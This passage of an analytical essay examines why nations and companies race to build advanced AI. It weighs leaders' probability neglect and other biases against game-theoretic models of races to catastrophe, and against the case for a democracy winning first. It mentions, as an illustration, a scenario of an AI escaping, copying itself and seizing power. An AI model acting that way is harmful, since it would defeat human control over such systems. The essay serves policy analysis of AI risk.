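Differences in how people learned about the risk mostly explain the contradiction. Tversky and Kahneman's students read the probabilities on a screen, whereas people outside the laboratory often have only their own experience to go on.

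Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), compared the two situations. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel choices such as one between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Half the students read a description of the options. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, one for each option, and each press showed an outcome drawn at random from that option. These students could press as often as they liked before deciding which option to play for money.

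Among the students who read the description, 64% took the sure loss, compared with only 28% of those who pressed the buttons. The rest took the gamble, even though its expected loss was slightly larger (3.2 points). Each percentage comes from just 25 students, and a point was worth two cents. But the gap went in the predicted direction in all five other choices and was statistically significant in four of them.

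Most of the students who pressed the buttons saw too few outcomes to judge how likely the rare event was. They typically pressed about 15 times, or seven times per button, and an event with a 10% probability has a 48% chance of not occurring in seven presses. Across the six choices, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied.

Some psychologists think that people who learn from experience underweight rare events only because the samples they see happen to contain too few of them. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, summarise the dispute and argue that there are other causes too. The dispute matters little for AI, because nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe.

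Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this gap can lead doctors and patients to disagree. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has seizures after a certain vaccination. The doctor knows the same figure but has vaccinated many children and has probably never seen it happen. People who build AI may be in the doctor's position, and people who read about its dangers may be in the parent's.

Leaders have both written warnings and their own experience, and experience may influence them more. When people choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend to start with the sure loss, but they switch to the gamble after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds. An official who takes a written warning seriously in January may take it less seriously by December if nothing has gone wrong.

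However, experience cannot explain every case in which people dismiss a risk. The people who said they would do without seat belts had just read the probability, and McClelland and colleagues' subjects also knew the probability they faced. The idea that people stop paying attention to probabilities below some threshold fits those results better.

### An AI catastrophe and a rival's victory

Companies have released one AI model after another without a catastrophe, and each release is like a press of the button that shows no loss. This record is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If every release carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, there would still be an 86% chance of getting through 15 releases safely. People also can't learn from experiencing the worst outcomes, because those would kill everyone.

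*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* draws a parallel with nuclear weapons. Because no nuclear war has happened so far, governments behave as if deterrence will work forever. The article argues that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they similarly have no experience of it. It adds that this complacency has one advantage, since a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence is less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it.

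A rival's victory is much easier to picture than an AI catastrophe. American officials know who leads China, and many grew up hearing about Sputnik and the Cold War. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* that people are often far more concerned about terrorism than about statistically larger dangers in ordinary life. Fear of Chinese dominance may work similarly, because it also involves a human enemy and a vivid outcome. An official who had this fear and dismissed the risk of an AI catastrophe would be more inclined to race.

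This account is plausible, but an official who puts the chance of Chinese dominance at 40% has good reason to worry and isn't necessarily fixating on it. Sunstein also warns that a vivid image can make an outcome seem more probable or make people forget about probability, and that in practice it is often hard to tell which has happened.

Several heads of AI companies warn publicly about catastrophe, which is a problem for this account. Company heads have watched more uneventful releases than anyone, so they should be the most dismissive of the danger. But they have also read more about it than most people, and we can't say what the experiments predict about them without knowing how they combine what they have read with what they have experienced.

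### Other biases, and which have held up

Expected value depends on the size of a harm as well as its probability, but people also neglect size, responding in much the same way to harms of very different scales. This habit is called scope neglect. In one experiment, people would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. A leader with this habit might treat an accident that kills a million people and one that kills everybody as roughly the same problem.

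In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang describe about twenty biases that could distort decisions about AI. Several would encourage people to dismiss risks. People expect life to continue as normal despite clear warnings (normalcy bias). They also overestimate their control over events, and Davies and Roy-Stang cite evidence that stress and competition worsen this illusion. If so, the race itself would make developers trust their systems too much.

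People also underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. In one experiment, participants could bet on drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red. Most chose the second bet, which had a 48% chance of winning, over the first, which had a 52% chance. With AI, any of several companies could cause the unlikely event. If ten developers each ran an independent 0.5% risk of causing a catastrophe, each could truthfully call its own risk small, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 5%.

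Psychologists have failed to reproduce many famous results over the past fifteen years, so it matters how well supported these effects are. The evidence for the illusion of control is good, and Presson and Benassi reviewed 53 experiments on it in 1996. The tendency to like things more as they become familiar, which could lead developers to trust a model they have worked on for months, also seems reliable. Bornstein reviewed 208 experiments on it in 1989 and called it robust. Other reviews support optimism bias, the belief that misfortune is more likely to happen to other people. But all these reviews rely largely on published studies, and journals have tended to publish experiments that found an effect.

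Davies and Roy-Stang report that some effects held up in a weaker form. In the original study of the conjunction fallacy, 85% of people rated a detailed description as more likely than a part of it, though it cannot be. A replication found 58%. The rate fell to 33% when people had a small incentive to answer correctly, and to 17% when they could consult two others. Leaders can consult their advisers, so they may make this error less often. Researchers once thought people ignored base rates (how often something happens in general), but later reviews suggest people only give them too little weight. Claims about social priming (that subtle social cues steer behaviour) and ego depletion (that willpower runs out with use) are still disputed.

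More importantly, hardly anyone has tested these biases on decisions about AI. Davies and Roy-Stang mostly describe how each bias might affect developers and policymakers, and propose experiments to test this. A list of twenty biases can also explain almost any decision in hindsight, so its length adds little to the case.

### The charge against people who fear AI

Critics of AI warnings say that the people who issue them neglect probability themselves. Human extinction is about as vivid as an outcome can be, and for decades films have shown machines wiping out humanity. On this view, people fear AI the way they fear the electric shock, reacting to the image of the outcome without considering how likely it is.

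Much of the evidence in this field supports the critics as much as their opponents. Sunstein describes experiments in which people who heard conflicting accounts of a risk gave more weight to the alarming one, whether it came from industry or from government. Merely discussing an unlikely danger can make people more worried, even when most of what they hear is reassuring. Davies and Roy-Stang note that frequent doomsday headlines could make AI seem more dangerous than it is, just as frequent company advertising could make it seem safer. The conjunction fallacy also supports the critics, because a detailed story of how an AI escapes, copies itself and seizes power may be more convincing than a vague warning, even though every added detail makes the story less likely to come true exactly as told.

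The charge is fair against someone who would demand the same halt to AI development whether the chance of catastrophe was 10% or one in a million. But many people who warn about AI put the chance at several percent or more. With about eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 240 million lives, which would justify a great deal of caution even without fear. Critics can still argue that the evidence supports a figure far below 3%.

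### When rounding down to zero is reasonable

Some philosophers defend treating very small probabilities as zero. In a 2019 paper, Bradley Monton called this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714 to solve a puzzle about gambling. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the game's expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8), and the number of endings is unlimited, so the expected value is infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay even $50 to play. If we ignore every ending with a probability below 1 in 10,000, only the first 13 count, and the game's expected value falls to $13.

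The rule also protects people from extravagant promises. Suppose a stranger asks for $10 and offers to save a trillion lives by magic. If we give the stranger a one-in-a-billion chance of telling the truth, the $10 saves 1,000 lives on average, so maximizing expected value means paying. The stranger can overcome any amount of doubt by naming a bigger number. Some critics think that arguments about AI and extinction work the same way, with stakes so large that the probability hardly matters.

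The main difficulty is that the answer depends on how we divide up the danger. Suppose a government ignores risks below 1 in 10,000, and the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 20,000 each year. If it considers one year at a time, it will ignore the danger every year, even though the risk over a century is about 0.5%, which is 50 times the threshold. One could also split the danger by company or type of accident until every piece was small enough to ignore. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) write in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* that people may take more precautions, such as buying flood insurance, when they see the risk added up over a longer period.

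A defender of the rule can insist on adding up the probabilities across all years and routes to disaster before comparing the total with the threshold. That is reasonable, but far fewer dangers would then be small enough to ignore.

In any case, the rule was designed for risks far smaller than several percent. The French naturalist Buffon, an early supporter, set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. A 3% risk is 300 times larger. Anyone who rounded it down to zero would also have to ignore a 3% chance of dying in an operation or on a flight. A leader who sincerely believes that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a trillion can appeal to Nicolausian discounting, but one who puts it at 3% needs a different argument, such as that the benefits are worth the risk.

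### Catastrophes that nobody can picture

The political scientist James Fearon raises a doubt about superintelligence that doesn't depend on any number. He asks how we can "constructively define something" that "by hypothesis, we cannot currently conceive of". If nobody can say what a superintelligence would do, it is hard to see how a government could plan for it.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung read Fearon as giving a reason to discount the threat. They reply that something can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. Before modern medicine, people could hardly have imagined viruses, yet biological warfare became a real danger.

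They are right about probability, but Fearon's doubt is partly justified, because a government can't design a specific defence against powers that nobody can describe. It can still take general precautions. Port officials quarantined ships for centuries before anyone knew what caused the diseases on board. Governments could similarly slow AI development or require more testing without knowing exactly what a superintelligence would do.

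If Fearon is right to doubt that anyone can conceive of superintelligence well enough to plan for a catastrophe, then nobody can be confident that it would give the winner of the race a decisive advantage. Fearon seems to accept this, since he argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the measures a country could take to protect its nuclear weapons. Politicians are less consistent when they dismiss the catastrophe as science fiction but still race for the decisive advantage.

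## The case that incentives produce the race without any bias

Incentives could produce the race even if every leader weighed the probabilities correctly. Economists and political scientists have built models in which everyone reasons perfectly and still ends up with a result that none of them wanted. If the AI race works like that, correcting its leaders' zero-sum thinking and probability neglect would not stop it.

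### When clear-sighted sides race

Suppose two sides are developing advanced AI, and each chooses either care or speed. Coming first is worth 100 to either side, coming second is worth S, and a catastrophe is worth 0. A side that races while the other takes care comes first 90% of the time. Otherwise the odds are even. The risk of catastrophe, r, is 2% if both take care, 20% if one races and 30% if both do. Each side's expected payoff is

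(1 − r) × [100p + S(1 − p)]

where p is its chance of coming first. If S is 0 and both sides take care, for example, each gets 0.98 × 50 = 49. The table shows what one side gets in each situation. All the numbers are invented.

| Value of second place | Both careful | Racing alone | Careful alone | Both racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | 49 | 72 | 8 | 35 |
| S = 60 | 78.4 | 76.8 | 51.2 | 56 |
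| S = 80 | 88.2 | 78.4 | 65.6 | 63 |
| S = 80, but both sides take the risk to be zero | 90 | 98 | 82 | 90 |

When second place is worth nothing, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does (72 rather than 49 if the other is careful, 35 rather than 8 if it races). So both race and get 35 each, although each would get 49 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides end up worse off without either making a mistake.

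When second place is worth 60, the game becomes an assurance game, or stag hunt. Each side does best by matching what it expects the other to do, whether that is being careful (78.4 against 76.8 for racing) or racing (56 against 51.2 for being careful). With these numbers, a side should be careful only if it is more than 75% sure that the other will be. That is a lot of trust to expect between rival governments, especially since people tend to overestimate how zero-sum others' beliefs are.

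When second place is worth 80, each side does best by taking care, whatever the other side does. The game changes type when the value of second place, S, is about 56 and again when it is about 73.

Now suppose that second place is worth 80 but both sides believe it is worth nothing. They think they are in the top row, so they race, and each ends up with 63 instead of 88.2. They also race if they value second place correctly but treat the risk of catastrophe as zero, as in the bottom row. Either mistake alone is enough to start a race that both sides would have avoided had they judged correctly.

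The bottom row also shows that the two biases are connected. Without the catastrophe, the two sides' payoffs always add up to 180, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. A leader who dismisses the catastrophe therefore sees a zero-sum game, even if they know that second place is nearly as good as first.

The outcome also depends on whether one side or both are biased. If second place is worth 80 and only one side misjudges the situation, the other still does better by being careful (65.6 against 63). But if second place is worth 60, one biased leader is enough to make both sides race.

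Two sides that race may be right that second place is worthless, they may be wrong about that, or they may be overlooking the danger. To tell which, we need to know how much second place in AI is worth and how large the risk is, and we can't get either number from the model.

One could object that the example treats the two choices as independent. *Against racing to AGI* grants that the case for racing has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If side B copies side A, then A is choosing between 49 and 35 in the top row, and care is the better choice even though second place is worthless. The objection works only if B can see what A is doing and would hold back if A did.

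### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman calculated how far competitors in a race would cut their safety precautions if each kept responding to the others' cuts.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

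The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill, so the one that skimps most on safety will win. If µ is large, the most skilled team usually wins whatever precautions it takes.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e the teams' enmity. Teams don't mind who wins if enmity is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if it is 1. In the earlier example, where S is the value of second place, enmity is 1 − S/100, so S = 60 corresponds to an enmity of 0.4.

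They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to another team is worth e times the safety level, because the AI succeeds only with that probability. The cut therefore gains the team ε × e × (safety level) / µ. It also has a cost, because the team might have won anyway (with probability 1/n), and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. That costs ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

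safety level = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, each team settles on a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Neither team has gained anything, since each still wins half the time. They would win just as often at complete safety, without any risk, but then either could gain by cutting a little.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Applied to four cases, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

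| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, lowering enmity or raising µ never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal (a high µ). In that case, with an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

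The most surprising result is that the race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it takes a 70% risk of disaster, because any more caution would let the runner-up overtake it. Full knowledge is usually the most dangerous case, but in the table's last row, where both enmity and µ are low, it is safer than teams knowing only their own capability.

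In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today companies release models that their rivals can test within hours, so the more dangerous cases, in which teams know more, probably fit better.

The model's teams are not biased. They know the exact risk they are taking, and they take it to keep someone else from winning. But the result depends heavily on enmity, and the model doesn't explain where enmity comes from. A team might have an enmity of 1 because a rival's victory really would be as bad as a disaster, or because its leaders wrongly believe it would be.

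### What rivals know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Real technology races depend partly on luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, includes chance and varies how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves a team's odds by more.

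Rivals who learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are nearly level and cut corners to get ahead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an early draft of this work, found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if the race is very decisive. In less decisive races, public knowledge is often safer.

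The draft also drops the earlier model's assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems are dangerous too, each side can leave some of the safety work to the other, as countries do with cutting carbon emissions. The more the overall risk depends on the loser, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because the loser tends to be weaker and to have done less safety work.

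A large gap between rivals may not calm both sides either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile will not use the risky technology unless it catches up, but greater hostility can change this. Emery and colleagues describe a related result in which a larger gap lowers the risk of disaster when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Whether the United States' lead over China is good news would then depend on how much each country fears the other.

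The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, shows how ignorance of a rival's progress can speed up a race. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations. Emery and colleagues think the project went ahead partly because the Americans did not know how far Germany had got. But they also note Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Americans kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. This is hard to explain by incentives alone, because the danger of losing to Germany had gone. Momentum, the wish to finish a great project, or a new rival may have driven the work instead.

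### Whether a greater danger slows the race

The models differ on whether a high enough risk of catastrophe would make leaders slow down, as one would expect it to. Why they differ matters more than how many fall on each side.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, consider two countries, exactly one of which will develop AGI first. The first gets A and the other gets B. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one, and if either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the added risk of catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

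(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and an assurance game when the left side is smaller. The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival does not. If first place is worth 100, second place 20, and the slower country has a 10% chance of winning, it comes to 0.4 × 80 = 32. A risk that costs each country more than 32 makes mutual restraint stable, provided each trusts the other.

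In this model, care is never the best choice whatever the rival does, except under unlikely assumptions, such as that slower development wins more often. Once one country accelerates, both face the full risk, so the other gains nothing by holding back. In the example at the start of this section, care could be the best choice whatever the rival did because a second racer raised the risk from 20% to 30%. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

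They also let the two countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, with some payoff from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain when careful development has a high payoff and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. With the figures above and a cost of 20, rushing is worth 12 more than restraint if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint is worthwhile when careful development yields at least about 1.3 more per round than rushing. If the chance is 50%, it has to yield 12 more. Restraint may therefore become harder as AGI gets close, which is when it would matter most. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does, but the threat is useless unless they can detect acceleration.

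*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares racing with a world where nobody builds superintelligence. If the other side pauses, building alone brings either victory or doom, so it is worth doing only if the probability of doom is below some limit. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that limit is 10%, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. If doom is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. Above the limit, the race is an assurance game in which both sides could agree to pause and neither would be tempted to cheat.

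The post correctly points out that the limit does not depend on how bad it is to lose. But the worse losing is, the more a side needs to trust its rival before it dares to pause. The limit does depend on how much a leader personally hopes to gain. One commenter notes that building superintelligence soon could determine whether an individual dies of old age or lives more or less forever. A leader who thinks like that might accept a far higher risk than the public would.

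The gloomiest answer comes from Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In this model, the side that deploys AGI first takes nearly the whole prize, and if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, both sides suffer equally. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe costs each side 500, and deployment costs 10. The payoffs are then

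- for deploying first, 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −30
- for letting the rival deploy, −0.2 × 500 = −100

Deploying first is terrible, but letting the rival do it is worse. The expected loss from catastrophe (100) is the same either way, so it cancels out when a side compares the two. Deploying first beats coming second whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, but it is profitable in expectation only above 137.5. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". Doubling the loss from a catastrophe to 1,000 leaves the lower limit at 12.5 and raises the upper one to 262.5. A worse catastrophe therefore deters neither side and widens the range in which both race at an expected loss.

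By contrast, a country in a nuclear standoff can expect to survive if it does not strike first. The damage a nuclear war would do is therefore only a reason not to strike, and the greater the damage, the stronger the reason to wait.

Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys, which would give each side 0, much better than −30. A side that trusted its rival to wait would therefore wait too, as in an assurance game. Tan replies in effect that the race is already under way, so each side should assume the other will accelerate. This makes the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues smaller than it looks, because in their assurance game, too, both countries race if each expects the other to, however terrible the catastrophe.

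An article on the suicide region published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that it is rational "to ignore the risk". This makes it hard to diagnose probability neglect by checking whether a decision changes with the odds. If the chance that the AGI is safe falls from 80% to 40% in the example, deploying first still beats coming second (−270 against −300). A leader who sees the danger clearly would act like one who dismisses it, as long as both are sure that the rival will deploy.

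Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race. Suppose a side thinks its own AGI would be 80% safe and its rival's only 70% safe. The advantage of deploying first then grows from 70 to 120, because letting the rival go first would now raise the risk of catastrophe. Tan calls the extra 50 a "saviour premium", and it rises with the severity of the catastrophe. Bias could easily re-enter the explanation here. If each side believes it is the safer one, at least one of them is wrong, and overconfidence is among the best-known biases in leaders.

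In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to improve their AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Whenever the better AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster can occur that would permanently end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, both firms race in the only equilibrium of the simple kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. When it is moderate, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and even selfish firms can slow down without a government forcing them to.

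Here, unlike in Tan's model, a firm's restraint can reduce the danger. Firms can watch each other and respond, a firm in the lead lowers the risk by pausing, and no single moment decides the contest forever. In Tan's model, waiting only leaves the decision to the rival. Whether danger slows the AI race therefore depends largely on whether one competitor's caution would reduce the danger or only change who causes it. A company with a long lead can do more about the risk than one of five companies that are almost level.

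A risk that is low in Fudenberg and Koh's sense may still be alarming. Suppose each firm's profits grow by 10% a year when both race and by 5% when both keep pace with safety research, and racing carries a constant risk of disaster. The two firms are then better off slowing down together only if that risk is above 5% a year. Society would want them to slow down at a much lower risk, because most of the harm would fall on others. The firms in the model judge the danger correctly but count only their own lost profits.

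Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that ignorance makes the race safer. The results differ because teams in the older model choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other, so more information only helps them decide when to cut corners. In a contest that lasts years, information also lets rivals catch each other cheating.

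*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. If a country builds data centres to defend itself against cyberattacks, its rival may think it is preparing to dominate and respond in kind. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, and it can turn an assurance game into a race even when both governments would prefer to hold back. Governments may also go further and sabotage each other's progress. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who can do this, and finds that in a single round both do, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

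### More companies, more danger

AI companies race as hard as countries do, which zero-sum thinking does not easily explain. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers an explanation based on incentives. In its model, each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. As the number of firms rises, each spends a larger share on speed. Splitting the same total resources among more firms therefore makes AGI both arrive sooner and become more dangerous.

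Beyond a certain number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that achieves it, but firms still race. Dziuda explains why in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This result is close to Tan's suicide region, though Dziuda reaches it by different reasoning.

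Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on safety depends on whether there are more firms than the critical number. Extra money makes AGI more dangerous when there are many firms, but can make it safer when there are few, because they can afford to spend more on safety as well. Limits on computing power would therefore improve safety in an industry with many firms, but might reduce it in one with only two or three serious competitors.

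The model can also explain why executives warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. A firm that would like a slower race but would fall behind if it slowed down alone has good reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. A firm that understands it is in a bad race would be expected to make such requests, which the Harris School article says need not be public-spirited. A firm might also want rules that hurt its competitors more than itself.

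Whether competition causes companies to neglect safety is harder to establish. Tan cites OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under control, after both its leaders had resigned. Several safety researchers who left leading companies that year said that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety. This evidence is consistent with a race to the bottom, but it is equally consistent with managers thinking the danger was remote, and a single reorganisation can have many causes.

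### Where the payoffs come from

All these models use assumed payoffs. Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing and the rival won't wait, and a suicide region follows. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can pause and watch each other, and restraint becomes possible. The conclusions follow from the assumptions, but nobody has measured what second place in AI is worth or how much risk each competitor adds. The models therefore prove that a race can happen without bias, but they can't prove that the actual race is free of it.

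The players act on what they believe about the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks, and list differing perceptions among the things their model leaves out. If an American president thinks second place is worth 0 when it is really worth 80, the president will race for reasons that look rational. An analyst who built a model from the advisers' estimates would then find a prisoner's dilemma and conclude that no one was biased.

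The worked example suggests that leaders' interest in an agreement to hold back is one sign of whether they are biased. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 35 if both race and 49 if both hold back, so each would gain 14 from an agreement it could trust. In the bottom row, where both sides take the risk to be zero, they expect 90 either way and see no point in an agreement. Leaders who race only because of their incentives should therefore want a reliable way to stop together and be willing to make concessions for it. Leaders who dismiss the risk of catastrophe should be indifferent to an agreement or suspect that it is a trick to take away their lead.

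## The case that the contest is real and worth winning

A leader who thinks second place in AI is worth nothing may be right. Supporters of the race believe that whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate everyone else permanently, so they want a democracy to build it first. If they are right about that danger, the contest between countries is close to zero-sum, and seeing it that way is not a bias.

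### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early statement of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. It has five steps:

1. AGI may come soon. Aschenbrenner thought 2027 "strikingly plausible".
2. AGI could do AI research itself, so AI would improve much faster and superintelligence might soon follow.
3. The first country to get there may gain a decisive advantage, because armies without superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed".
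4. An authoritarian state with that advantage could make its rule permanent.
5. The democracies therefore have to get there first.

The second step is that AGI could turn a lead of a few months into one of several years. If the United States reached AGI six months before China, and AGI made research ten times faster (both numbers are invented), the United States would have made five years of progress at the old pace by the time China got there. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls this view the dominance doctrine, and notes that it also depends on the winner being able to control what it has built.

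Parts of the argument have reached American policy. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration wants "global AI dominance", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Its AI Action Plan, *Winning the AI Race*, also promotes exports of American AI, so it is partly about markets. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, similarly says a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the models that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks China already leads in the second, because people downloaded its free Qwen models three billion times in six months.

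By early 2025, Amodei was arguing for limits on selling advanced chips to China so that the United States would stay ahead. In a passage that appears in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), he wrote that even if the two countries had equally good AI, China could probably put more talent and money into military uses. He argued that this, combined with China's large industrial base, might give it a commanding lead in everything.

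When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, he said democracies could slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons. Chinese developers would run the same risk of losing control that American companies are trying to prevent, and if they avoided it, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

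A second argument for racing is that a lead gives the leader time for safety work. Aschenbrenner wrote that a healthy lead would give the United States "room to maneuver", because it could use some of the lead to make superintelligence safe. Once it was clearly winning, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) adds that if American and Chinese companies were neck and neck, they would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would be more reluctant to regulate them.

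### How soon and how fast

The first two steps look stronger now than they did in 2024. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecast timelines have shortened quickly since then, and many people now expect AGI within a decade. AI has also begun to speed up its own development. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

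The speed of AI research depends partly on computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The gain in speed is smaller because researchers can't run every experiment at the same time. If this relationship held at larger scales, making research ten times faster would take roughly 90 times the computing power. Very rapid self-improvement remains possible, because smarter AI could also speed up research without more chips. But the country with more chips has an advantage that a rival can't remove with a clever idea.

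### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI models into one index. By that index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Estimates of the gap can differ a great deal, even for a single model. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had seen, and concluded that it was about eight months behind. The results DeepSeek chose to publish implied a gap of only two months. In its technical paper, DeepSeek conceded a gap of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

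CAISI's estimate is probably more reliable than the two-month figure, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and kept some of them private. On a well-known set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI has its own reasons to find an American lead, but these differences are hard to explain that way. They also help explain the gap of just 2.7% in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports. When both countries' models do well on a test, a small difference in scores can represent many months of work.

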